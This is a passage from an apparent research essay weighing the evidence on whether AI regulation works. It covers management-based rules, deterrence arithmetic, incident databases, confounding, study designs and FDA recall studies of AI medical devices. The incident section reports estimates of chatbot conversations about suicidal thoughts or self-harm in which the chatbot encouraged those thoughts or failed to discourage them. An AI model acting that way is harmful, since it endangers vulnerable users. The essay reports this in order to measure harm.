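The law also had some effects beyond paperwork. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers avoided the tools altogether, even though the city had taken no enforcement action. One company told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. These are changes in practice, the second step of the ladder. They don't show that hiring became fairer, because the people who now read the applications may be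 more biased than the software, and nobody has to audit them. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, but the study may not cover applicants rejected by a tool.

The reply doesn't refute the paperwork view, however. Krawiec was writing about companies that faced criminal fines, a serious penalty, and she argued that a compliance programme could reduce those fines whether or not it worked. A strict regime can therefore have the same problem if its officials give credit for documents. The savings banks of the 1980s were heavily regulated, and they too looked safer on paper while taking more risk.

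## The view that it depends on the rule and its enforcement

Savings banks around Texas were under the same federal rules as savings banks elsewhere, but took on much more risk once most of their supervisors had left. People who hold the third view take such cases as a sign that we should ask what a rule demands and what officials can see when they check, rather than how much regulation there is. Most of the research behind this view concerns food, chemicals and pollution, so applying it to AI is largely inference.

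### Three kinds of rule

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a company's work they target. A rule can prescribe a technique, such as fitting a particular filter to a chimney. It can require a result, such as keeping emissions below a limit, and leave the method to the company. Or it can require a management process, in which the company studies its own risks and writes a plan to reduce them. Many rules of this last kind also require the company to follow its plan, but some don't.

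The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) notes that management rules are sometimes called "performance-based". This label is misleading because a company can have a complete risk-management system and still get bad results.

Technique rules suit industries where companies work in similar ways and technology changes slowly, because officials can find a good method once and require it everywhere. They suit some AI security measures fairly well. A second proof of identity at login makes sense for both banks and hospitals, and an inspector can check whether it is switched on. Technique rules are much less suitable for model maintenance. Suppose a regulator required every hospital to retrain its model for predicting patient deterioration each January. A hospital whose patients changed in March could run an outdated model for ten months and still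 comply, while another hospital would have to replace a model that was working well.

Result rules suit problems that officials can measure cheaply. For those problems, Coglianese and Lazer expect result rules to cost less than technique rules, because each company can pick the cheapest method that works. For the hospital, the rule might require the model to catch at least 80% of the patients who deteriorate. But only about 50 patients deteriorate in a month, so a model that catches 80% on average could score anywhere from about 70% to 90% in any one month by luck. Good treatment also distorts the count, because if a doctor answers an alert and the patient never gets worse, the alert looks like a false alarm. Security is even harder to measure, since a year without a break-in may only mean that nobody tried.

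Management rules suit industries where companies differ and results are hard to measure. Much of AI fits that description, so in theory management rules are the best choice, mainly because other kinds of rule fit worse. A hospital, for example, knows its patients, staff and software better than any official does. However, Coglianese and Lazer warn that the same conditions can make it hard for officials to tell what good management is. An official who can't measure whether a model works, or say how the hospital should maintain it, will also struggle to judge the hospital's plan for testing it. So the kind of rule that seems to suit AI best is also the easiest to satisfy with documents alone. New York's hiring-software law is a rudimentary example, since it requires employers to gather information about a tool but not to act on it.

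### What happened with meat and fish

In the late 1990s, management rules began requiring American meat and fish processors to identify the points where food could become contaminated, set and monitor a limit for each one, and keep records.

Meat plants were inspected much more closely than fish processors. The Department of Agriculture had staff in every meat plant continuously and tested products against limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so it combined a management rule with a result rule. The FDA, which oversees fish, could visit each processor only once a year and look at a single product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

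The share of meat and poultry samples with *Salmonella* fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Yet when the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly all involving an incomplete analysis of hazards. The documents were poor while the outcome improved, which is the reverse of paper compliance. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that such before-and-after figures don't control for other causes. The figures also can't separate the effect of the plans from that of the testing. There is no comparable figure for fish because the FDA didn't track the bacteria, though it did find better sanitary practices.

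How often inspectors need to visit depends on what they are checking. Coglianese and Lazer note that an occasional visit is enough to confirm that a company has installed refrigeration, but a company may clean its work surfaces only when an inspector is there. Occasional checks are also less reliable for an AI model that its developer can update any week, because the model may have changed since the last check.

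### Plans that companies didn't have to follow

In the 1990s, 14 states passed laws that made factories review their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants to compare plants that were subject to these laws with plants that weren't.

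Bennear found that plants under the planning laws cut the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source. These changes in both outcomes and practices are evidence against the view that rules about plans only produce plans.

However, the outcome data came from the plants' own reports, and plants had to report only above certain thresholds. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds of a chemical used in a year, and a plant cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, its releases disappear from the record even though it may be releasing almost as much as before. Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the project that produced Bennear's study, estimate that this effect could account for up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts. Bennear's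 comparison is less exposed to this problem because plants in other states had reporting thresholds too. The thresholds would bias it only if plants under planning laws fell below them more often than other plants did. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper, closer monitoring could also distort the figures, raising or lowering reported releases depending on whether regulators could verify the reports.

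Massachusetts required plants to write a plan but not to carry it out. Even so, Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of plants there said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. One likely reason is that a plant that uses less of a chemical spends less on it.

Coglianese and Lazer explain this with a simple model, in which a company first decides whether to study a problem and then whether to act on what it finds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a study will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the company on average, so the company won't do it if it costs $150,000. But if the law requires the study and it reveals the saving, the company will act on it without further pressure.

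The case is different if acting on the findings helps the public but costs the company money. The regulator then has to enforce the plan as well as the planning, which can discourage companies from looking for hazards. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a hazard that the regulator will make the company fix for $2 million. On average the study now loses the company $100,000, so the company has a reason not to do it. A hospital that had to replace any model that failed a test would have the same reason not to test. This is why Coglianese and Lazer think regulators will usually need to enforce both the planning and the follow-through.

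The two interests overlap only partly for the hospital. It would gain from reducing its model's false alarms, which waste nurses' time. It has less to gain from finding the patients the model missed, because nobody is likely to blame the software. A rule that required only a plan would probably reduce false alarms more than missed patients.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

A company that cares only about cost will comply when the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is greater than the cost of complying. The numbers in this section are invented.

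Suppose it costs a hospital $200,000 a year to test its model on its own patients. The fine for not testing is $10 million, but officials catch only 1% of the hospitals that don't test. The expected fine is $100,000, so it is cheaper not to test. Testing would still cost more if the fine were $15 million, because the expected fine would be only $150,000. If the fine were $1 million but officials caught 30% of them, the expected fine would be $300,000 and the hospital would test.

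The chance of detection depends on what inspectors check as well as how often they visit. Suppose a rule requires hospitals to test an AI model and report the results, and the fine for breaking it is $1 million. Inspectors visit half of all hospitals each year. The report costs $10,000 to write, and a hospital can fill it with the developer's figures instead of running its own test. On a visit, inspectors always notice a missing report. If they only read reports, they notice a missing test on 4% of visits. If they run the model on the records of past patients, they notice a missing test on 60% of visits.

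| What the hospital does | Expected yearly cost if inspectors read the report | Expected yearly cost if inspectors run the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Writes a report without testing | $30,000 | $310,000 |
| Tests the model and writes a report | $210,000 | $210,000 |

When inspectors only read reports, filing one without testing is by far the cheapest choice. Visiting every hospital instead of half of them would raise the cost of that choice to just $50,000. The fine would have to exceed $10 million before testing became cheaper. But if inspectors run the model, testing is the cheapest choice even with the original fine and number of visits.

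Inspectors who can do this are hard to find. The meat inspectors could see whether a plant followed its plan, but they generally lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials at the two largest inspection offices estimated they would need up to five more years to review all the plans, and a software developer could replace an AI model several times in that period.

### When companies keep their promises

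Real companies don't all behave like the one in the arithmetic. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when a promise to self-police led to better compliance among American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act.

Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, which fits the arithmetic. But they were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties, which doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Perhaps a plant that volunteers already means to improve, while a plant under threat may promise whatever will end the threat. Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace deterrence-based enforcement.

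The study is about air pollution, and plants were not randomly assigned to close surveillance, so the ones regulators watched may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that an AI regulator could reasonably trust a hospital with a good record to do more of its own testing, and would have less reason to trust a company with a bad record to do the same.

Customers, as well as officials, can check whether companies follow a rule. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China certified under ISO management standards, which are international rules for how a company organises its work. How far the certified companies complied depended partly on how closely customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected from those customers. A hospital chain might influence developers in a similar way by testing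 software before renewing a contract.

### Can the view be wrong?

"It depends" can explain almost anything. If a regime succeeds, its defenders can say that the rule suited the problem and officials enforced it well. If it fails, they can say that one of those things was missing. To avoid this, researchers have to classify the rule and its enforcement before they look at the results. The view then makes predictions that could turn out to be false:

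- Closer checking reduces errors even if the wording of the rule stays the same, while a longer rule with the same checking does little.
- Companies improve whatever inspectors examine, so inspectors who read reports get better reports and inspectors who run models get better models.
- Rules that require only a plan work mainly where companies gain from acting on what they find.
- Rules that require a result work best where officials can count failures quickly and cheaply.

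This view would be less plausible if an unenforced disclosure duty cut errors as much as official testing did, or if a regulator tested models and punished failures for years and performance did not improve.

The savings banks fit well with the prediction about checking. Bennear's result fits only if the factories gained from acting on their plans. Coglianese and Lazer had stated that condition four years earlier, so the critics' complaint about adding conditions after seeing a result does not apply here.

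All three views are even harder to test when the harm is a disaster. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, an expert committee's report on rules for preventing catastrophes, observes that the effect of such rules is inherently difficult to assess because catastrophes are already rare. Researchers can count the patients a hospital model misses each month, but they could wait decades to learn whether a rule had prevented an AI failure from blacking out a region.

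### Where the three views disagree

The disagreements that evidence could help to settle are these:

1. **Whether more regulation means safer AI overall.** People who think regulation works expect heavily regulated industries to have fewer errors and breaches. People who expect paperwork predict better files and similar errors. Those who think it depends expect no clear pattern until someone separates the kinds of rule.
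2. **Whether review before sale keeps unreliable products out.** It may do so, or it may mostly check that the developer has submitted the right documents.
3. **Whether disclosure changes what buyers do.** Hospitals might act on the facts they receive about a model, or just file them.
4. **Whether supervisors' questions improve models.** Continuing oversight could make a bank's models more accurate, or only make its validation reports longer.
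5. **Whether compliance with security standards keeps attackers out.** A technique rule could close the routes that most attackers use, or it could leave companies defending against last year's attacks.
6. **Whether reporting is enough without the power to stop a product.** People who think it depends expect crash reports to change little unless officials investigate them and can take vehicles off the road.

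## Do more heavily regulated sectors have safer AI?

Nobody knows yet. No published study appears to have compared AI failures across industries while separating the effect of regulation from other differences between the industries.

Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma (2026), in *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors*, reviewed research on how regulation influences AI in healthcare, finance, energy and defence. They kept 45 of 629 search results. The methods they list are mainly case studies, engineering evaluations and policy analyses. A case study can show how one hospital coped with a rule, but not whether hospitals under stricter rules have fewer failures. They searched in April and May 2025 and were as interested in innovation as in safety, so they may have missed relevant work.

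The comparisons that do exist cover documents, companies' accounts of their own practices, or incidents in the news.

### Comparing documents

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026. They used a language model to record which of 14 sectors and 24 kinds of risk each document addressed, and in how much detail. They then compared this coverage with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5.

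Finance and healthcare had the widest gaps between vulnerability and coverage. The experts gave finance and insurance a median rating of 5, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks. But only 93 documents mentioned the sector, and 36 of those described specific AI measures in any detail. Only 20% of the documents about fraud and scams mentioned finance. Public administration, which the experts thought less vulnerable to most risks, appeared in 392 documents.

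The archive that supplied the documents mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI without being directed at it, so it doesn't show that American banks use AI with hardly any rules. It also includes proposals that never became law. Hung and colleagues note that finance and healthcare are heavily regulated in general, and they warn that a wide gap doesn't prove a lack of protection.

These counts would rank banking far below public administration in regulatory intensity, which is probably backwards. An industry with strong older regulations may need fewer new texts about AI. Neither the counts nor the experts' opinions about vulnerability measure how often AI fails.

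Company reports are no better a guide to failures. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) covers the annual reports of British listed companies. In 2025, about half the reports from London's main market mentioned AI as a risk, but only 6.4% of those from the junior market for smaller companies did. Energy companies rarely mentioned AI risk, perhaps because only 21% of their reports mentioned using AI. Data infrastructure companies mentioned AI risk least of any sector, although 55% of their reports mentioned using AI. These figures probably reflect company size and reporting habits at least as much as danger.

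A disclosure rule can even make such documents less informative. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), US companies that warned investors about cyberattacks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. In 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, issued guidance on disclosing these risks. Companies then began to include warnings regardless of their exposure, and the link with later breaches weakened.

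### Asking companies about their practices

Surveys provide somewhat more direct evidence because companies report what they do. The *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), from the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton, covers 950 business leaders in ten industries, but not healthcare. According to Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026), bankers were more likely than leaders in any other industry to say that their AI controls were untested. It found that 18% of bankers were fully confident of passing an independent audit of those controls, compared with 22% of leaders across all industries. Claims Journal (2026) reports 24% for insurers.

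Banks are among the most closely supervised companies in the survey, so this result is evidence against the view that regulation works, but it is weak evidence. Grant Thornton surveyed only 50 bankers, so 18% is nine people, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 31%. The firm doesn't give a figure for untested controls, so nobody can tell how far banks were from second place.

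Banks may also be at an earlier stage with AI. Across all industries, 7% of leaders at organisations still piloting AI were very confident of passing an audit, compared with 74% at organisations that had fully integrated it. Only one of the 50 bankers reported full integration. A banker who has faced examiners may also mean something stricter by "tested" than a media executive does. Grant Thornton asked about confidence, not whether the models work, and it sells advice on AI governance.

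*Banking on trust* (2026), Deloitte's survey of 135 senior leaders at large banks worldwide, found that 72% of banks had entered fewer than half of their AI uses in a central register. Listing models is the first step in model risk management, so supervision evidently hasn't made even that step routine for AI. But the survey covered only banks, and unsupervised companies may register an even smaller share of their AI uses.

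The Internet Security Alliance, an industry body, asked security chiefs in defence, energy, health, finance and information technology about the problems AI was causing them. The security chiefs prepared a review for each sector, and AI tools then identified eight findings common to all five, which Clinton, the alliance's president, described in 2026. In every sector, even the most capable companies were adopting AI faster than they could govern it. All five reviews also concluded that annual assessments and fixed certificates can't provide assurance about systems that retrain, gain new tools and change their behaviour between assessments.

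Information technology is much less regulated than finance or health, yet its security chiefs described the same problems. This is weak evidence that regulation does not have a large effect, because the alliance was looking for common ground, and because two sectors can share a problem even if it is ten times as common in one of them.

The alliance also had a policy in mind before it started. Clinton explains that the project was based on a model in which government relies more on incentives than on mandates, and all five sectors preferred incentives too. Clinton argues that five separate regimes for one shared problem multiply costs without adding security, but none of the eight findings measures costs or security.

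### Counting incidents

Incident databases are more promising because they record outcomes. Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit reports, mostly news articles, which human editors check. The OECD runs another database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second.

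Part of the difference comes from how the OECD collects its data. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models identify which events are AI incidents and label each one, including by industry. An article published more than four days after an event may enter the monitor as a new incident. The OECD accepts that its records probably cover only some of the world's AI incidents.

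The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups events by theme, such as child safety or cyberattacks, not by industry. Deloitte, however, used the OECD's monitor to claim that financial services now has more publicly reported AI incidents and hazards than any other industry. Finance had 5.2% of the total in 2025, which would be a surprisingly small share for the industry with the most. Deloitte treats the rising numbers as a sign of rising risk.

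A regulated industry can have safer AI but more recorded failures if its companies report a larger share of them. Suppose two industries each run 1,000 AI systems. In the regulated industry, 20 systems fail in a year and companies report 80% of the failures. In the unregulated industry, 50 fail and companies report 10%. An incident database would then contain 16 failures from the regulated industry and 5 from the unregulated one, making the safer industry look about three times worse.

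The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

*recorded incidents = systems in use × failure rate × share of failures reported*

In the example, the unregulated industry's failure rate is 2.5 times the regulated industry's. The database will therefore rank the two industries wrongly whenever the regulated one reports a share of its failures more than 2.5 times the share the unregulated one reports. If the unregulated industry were then required to report failures and began reporting 80% of them, as the regulated industry does, its recorded failures would rise from 5 to 40 even though its systems had become no worse.

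Reporting bias can make one regulated industry look more dangerous than it is and another look safer, so researchers can't correct for it by assuming that regulated industries always report more. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to be more likely to capture incidents in regulated sectors, for instance when a regulator investigates a fatal crash. But *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) suggests that visibility to consumers also affects which incidents are recorded. In one database, media and entertainment had the most incidents, followed by cars and politics, while telecommunications and electricity supply were under-represented. HCLTech, a technology vendor, adds in *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* that confidentiality keeps incidents in finance out of public view.

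The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. That would fill some gaps, but it would probably raise the count most in industries that have active regulators.

Companies rarely report their own AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three databases into a list of 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to the SEC filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported only 33 of these (1.7%) themselves. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounted for 76% of the matched incidents, so an industry comparison based on them would mostly compare a few very large firms.

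Reporting laws won't solve this soon either. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish the reports. They add that the Californian law and a New York law that starts in 2027 cover only a handful of leading AI developers and a few kinds of extreme event, without public disclosure.

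Another missing figure is exposure, the number of systems in use. Deloitte found that finance had 20% more recorded incidents by May 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. Over roughly the same time, the share of employees using AI every week rose from 30% to 63%. If both figures are right, incidents per user fell by about 40%. This estimate is rough because the 30% covers financial services in general and the 63% covers large banks. More use per person would also change the result.

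Mengesha and colleagues did a more careful version of this calculation for chatbots. They estimated how many conversations American users had with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. The number of harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, even though their share fell from 60% to about 33%, because all conversations of this kind rose from about 4 million to 12 million. They had to extrapolate much of this from OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, and they have only medium confidence in their conclusion.

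*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also proposes correcting for the delay between an event and its report and for surges in public attention. Researchers could apply such methods to whole industries if companies published how many systems they run and how often they use them.

Mengesha and colleagues couldn't tell whether the risk from cyberattacks and deepfake scams was rising or falling, partly because failed attacks mostly go unreported. If only successful attacks are counted, a bank that repels 990 of 1,000 attacks looks less secure, with ten breaches, than a shop that repels neither of its two.

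### Differences that have nothing to do with regulation

Even a complete record of failures wouldn't settle the question, because of confounding.

Wealth tends to make regulation look more effective than it is. If AI fails less often in banks than in restaurants, that may be because banks are richer. A large bank can afford good models and a team to test them, and might pay for both even if no supervisor required it. The security chiefs in Clinton's account reported that community banks, rural hospitals and mid-sized utilities face the same attackers as their larger rivals with a fraction of the staff and money.

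The riskiness of the task tends to make regulation look worse, as with the urgent medical software that the FDA oversees. In the invented figures below, each industry has 1,000 AI systems:

| | Regulated industry | Unregulated industry |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 48 of 800 systems fail (6%) | 16 of 200 systems fail (8%) |
| Easy tasks | 2 of 200 systems fail (1%) | 12 of 800 systems fail (1.5%) |
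| All tasks | 50 of 1,000 systems fail (5%) | 28 of 1,000 systems fail (2.8%) |

A regulated industry can have a lower failure rate than an unregulated one on both hard and easy tasks, but a higher rate overall because a larger share of its tasks are hard. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Researchers can avoid it by comparing systems that do similarly difficult tasks, but they need to know what each system does, and incident databases seldom include systems that work.

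Companies also choose what to use AI for. Grant Thornton reports that many banks are still piloting AI in low-risk areas such as reconciling accounts. A bank that doesn't use AI for lending decisions will have few AI failures in lending, even if it tests its systems poorly.

It isn't obvious how to count AI uses that regulation deters. If a bank avoids a risky use because it expects trouble from its regulator, regulation has prevented failures. A study that compared only systems in use would miss this benefit, as well as any harm from loan officers making worse decisions than the AI would have.

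### How researchers could find out

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by comparing companies that are regulated differently mainly because of chance, timing or a small difference in size.

Random inspection worked as a study design for workplace injuries in California. A health regulator could list the hospitals that use a model to predict which patients will deteriorate, and choose half of them at random for an inspection that tests the model. The two halves would then have about the same mix of rich and poor hospitals, and of easy and hard cases. As in California, researchers would need an independent count of the harm, which here would come from medical records rather than the hospitals' own incident reports.

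A trial that counted only failed systems would have to be large. Suppose 5% of systems fail in a year without inspection. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 systems in each group. Detecting a fall proportionally as small as the 9.4% drop in Californian injuries would take about 32,000 in each group. Counting errors within each system would be more practical, since a single hospital model makes thousands of predictions a year.

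Rules often apply to some companies before others. Suppose a testing rule starts for large hospitals in 2027 and for small ones in 2029. Between 2026 and 2028, the error rate falls from 5% to 3% at large hospitals and from 6% to 5% at small ones. The drop at small hospitals suggests that errors at large ones would have fallen by one percentage point without the rule, perhaps because developers had improved their models. The rule's estimated effect is the remaining one-point drop.

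AI is improving so quickly that a before-and-after comparison would almost always make a new rule look more effective than it is. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. That is encouraging for disclosure, but a similar result for AI would mean little without a comparison group of companies that the rule didn't yet cover.

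Comparing two groups with staggered dates can still mislead if their trends already differed, or if companies start preparing years before their deadline. Researchers also need data that begin well before the rule takes effect. Mengesha and colleagues found that the available incident data would be hard to match to the period of a particular policy.

Some rules apply, or apply more strictly, only above a certain size, such as the $30 billion in assets used in American guidance on bank models. A bank with $31 billion in assets is probably much like one with $29 billion, so a sharp difference in model errors between banks just above and just below the line would suggest that the guidance caused it. The result might not apply to very large or very small banks. It would also be unreliable if banks deliberately stayed below the line or if other rules began at the same size. There may be too few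 banks near the line to detect anything but a large effect.

Companies under different rules often buy the same AI model, which complicates all three designs but is mostly not a problem when studying workplace inspections. If a hospital rule makes a developer fix a fault, the developer's other customers get the fix too. Researchers comparing hospitals with shops would then see no difference and might wrongly conclude that the rule had done nothing.

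The influence could also be harmful. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a theoretical model, without data, to examine rules that apply only to companies that adapt general-purpose AI for a particular use. In the model, weak rules of this kind can make the final product less safe, possibly because the original developer leaves more of the safety work to these companies. Suitable standards for both the developer and these companies improve safety in the model. A study of sector regulation would therefore have to check what developers did as well as what happened in the hospitals.

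## Medical devices: does review before sale keep unreliable AI out?

The studies of workplace inspectors and bank supervisors did not test the power to keep a product off the market. The FDA has this power over medical AI and publishes a list of the devices it allows, which now number more than 1,500, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Researchers have used the list to find out what makers tested before sale and which devices they later recalled. Makers have recalled a larger share of the devices that reached the market without a clinical study than of those that had one. But two research teams disagree about how much the lack of a study explains the difference, and nobody seems to have measured how many bad products the FDA keeps out.

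### How an AI device reaches the market

Nearly all AI devices take a route called 510(k), after a section of the law. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, went through the 903 devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024 and found that 877 of them (97.1%) had taken it. It works like this:

1. The maker picks a "predicate", an older device that is already legally on sale.
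2. The maker shows that the new device has the same kind of use and similar technology.
3. FDA staff decide whether the two are "substantially equivalent". For some lower-risk devices, an outside body that the FDA has accredited can do the review instead.
4. If they are equivalent, the maker can start selling, and the FDA publishes a summary.

None of this generally requires the maker to test the device on new patients. A device without a suitable predicate needs a more demanding review, but only 24 of the 903 devices had been through one.

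Suppose the developer of the hospital's deterioration model uses an older program that also warns of deterioration as its predicate. Equivalence then means that the new model is about as good as the old one. If nobody ever tested the old one on a ward, equivalence is little evidence that the new one works there. Windecker and colleagues add that the rules don't stop a developer from choosing a predicate that was voluntarily recalled.

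They also point out that 42 of the 43 recalled AI devices in their data came through 510(k), but so did nearly all the devices still on sale. Makers had recalled 4.8% of the devices that took the 510(k) route and one of the 24 (4.2%) that went through stricter review. With so few devices in the second group, the comparison can't show whether the stricter routes work better.

### Permission to change a model in advance

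A cleared model can go out of date as patients and equipment change, but its maker normally needs a new clearance to change it significantly. The maker can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each new version and what results that version must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release any version that meets it without applying again. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, traces the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

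A plan for the hospital model might let the developer retrain it twice a year and test each version on the records of 5,000 recent patients. The developer could release a version only if it caught at least 80% of the patients who deteriorated and raised no more than 100 false alarms per 1,000 patients. A version that caught 85% within the false-alarm limit could go out the same week. A version for children would need a new application because the plan doesn't mention children.

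These plans are attractive in principle because they work like a result rule and hospitals don't have to run an outdated model while waiting for paperwork. However, the maker runs the tests itself, on data it chooses. The recall studies don't separate devices with these plans from devices without them, so they can't show whether the plans keep models reliable.

### What makers test beforehand

Windecker and colleagues found reports of clinical performance studies, which test a device on patients or their data, for 505 of the 903 devices (55.9%). For another 218, the maker stated that it had done no such study. For the remaining 180, the public documents did not show whether the maker had done one.

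Many of the reported studies were fairly weak. Of the 505, 193 were retrospective, so the maker ran the device on records it already had. Only 41 followed patients forward in time without randomisation, and 12 were randomised trials. The makers of the other 259 didn't specify a design. So only 53 of the 903 devices, or about 6%, have a forward-looking study on the public record.

A retrospective study can show that the hospital model would have flagged 40 of last month's 50 deteriorating patients, but not whether nurses will answer the alerts or start ignoring them after the third false alarm of a shift.

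Buyers often can't find basic performance figures in these documents. Makers reported sensitivity, the share of real cases a device catches, for only 183 of the 505 devices with a study. Results by sex were available for 29% of the studies, and results by age for 23%.

All these figures describe public documents, the first step of the ladder. FDA reviewers see the whole application, which may include a good study that a thin public summary leaves out. A hospital that relies on the summary can't tell whether such a study exists.

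### Do untested devices fail more often?

Recalls are closer to an outcome measure. In a recall, a maker removes or corrects a product already on the market. For software, the correction may be just an update.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices, some several times, in 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these. The study also compared devices whose makers had reported some clinical validation with those whose makers had reported none.

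*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reused Windecker's list of 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. It added reports of device problems from an FDA database and safety notices from the regulators of 18 European countries.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices recalled | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 43 of 903 (4.8%) |
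| Group of concern | No reported validation | No information on whether there was a study |
| Measure | Odds ratio | Hazard ratio |
| Estimate | 2.8 | 1.39 |
| 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

The odds of recall are the number of recalled devices divided by the number not recalled. If makers recall 4 of every 100 validated devices, the odds are 4 to 96. Multiplying those odds by 2.8 gives a recall rate of about 10 in 100 for devices without validation. The interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and all of it is above 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

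A hazard ratio compares how quickly makers recall the devices in each group, so it accounts for how long each device has been on sale. The interval here includes 1, which would mean no difference. The estimate of 1.39 also applies only to devices whose documents don't make clear whether there was a study. For devices openly cleared without a study, Ren and colleagues estimate a 4.9% chance of recall within a year for a typical device, compared with 3.7% if there was a study. The intervals around those two figures overlap almost completely.

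Ren and colleagues still treat 1.39 as evidence of higher risk, because they require only an 80% probability that the true ratio is above 1. That is a low threshold for a study with more than 30 candidate factors and only 43 recalled devices, and some factors could meet it by chance.

Before any adjustment, their data look much like Lee's. Makers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with no information. The gap shrinks after adjustment for other differences, the biggest of which is hardware. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with a physical machine, but only 2.1% of those that are purely software. A scanner can have an electrical fault unrelated to its AI. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the medical specialty, the type of company and whether clearance came before 2020, but not for hardware. If makers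 of physical machines report clinical studies less often, part of the 2.8 reflects hardware rather than the lack of a reported study.

However, Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much. Their model also controls for reported problems, such as wrong outputs and software faults. If poor testing leads to wrong outputs and wrong outputs lead to recalls, controlling for the outputs hides some of the harm done by poor testing. Their method also pulls weak effects towards zero, which is sensible with so few recalls but can shrink a real effect. Without better data, the safest conclusion is that the effect of missing validation is probably below 2.8 and may be above 1.39.

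The two studies don't independently confirm each other, because both start from the FDA's list and most of the devices must be the same. *PROACTIVE-AI* (2026) isn't independent either, because it uses Lee's dataset to build a tool for predicting recalls. The strongest predictor in its model was the number of patients in a device's clinical trials, but a very different pattern would have been surprising from that dataset.

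Neither study shows that a clinical trial would have prevented the recalls. A company that runs a trial voluntarily is probably careful in other ways too, so forcing a careless company to run one might help less than these comparisons suggest.

### What a recall can and can't reveal

Like incident databases, recall records contain only the faults that someone found. Suppose two devices have the same fault, and each hospital that uses one has a 2% chance per year of noticing and reporting it. If 500 hospitals use the first device, at least one is almost certain to report the fault within a year. If five hospitals use the second, the chance is about 10%. The second device will then probably look safer in the recall records, even though it has the same fault.

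In Lee's study, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of recall of other companies' devices. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pushing these companies to launch too early. That is possible, but large companies also tend to have more customers who can notice a fault and more staff to handle complaints, which may also explain the difference. The study doesn't adjust for how many hospitals use each device.

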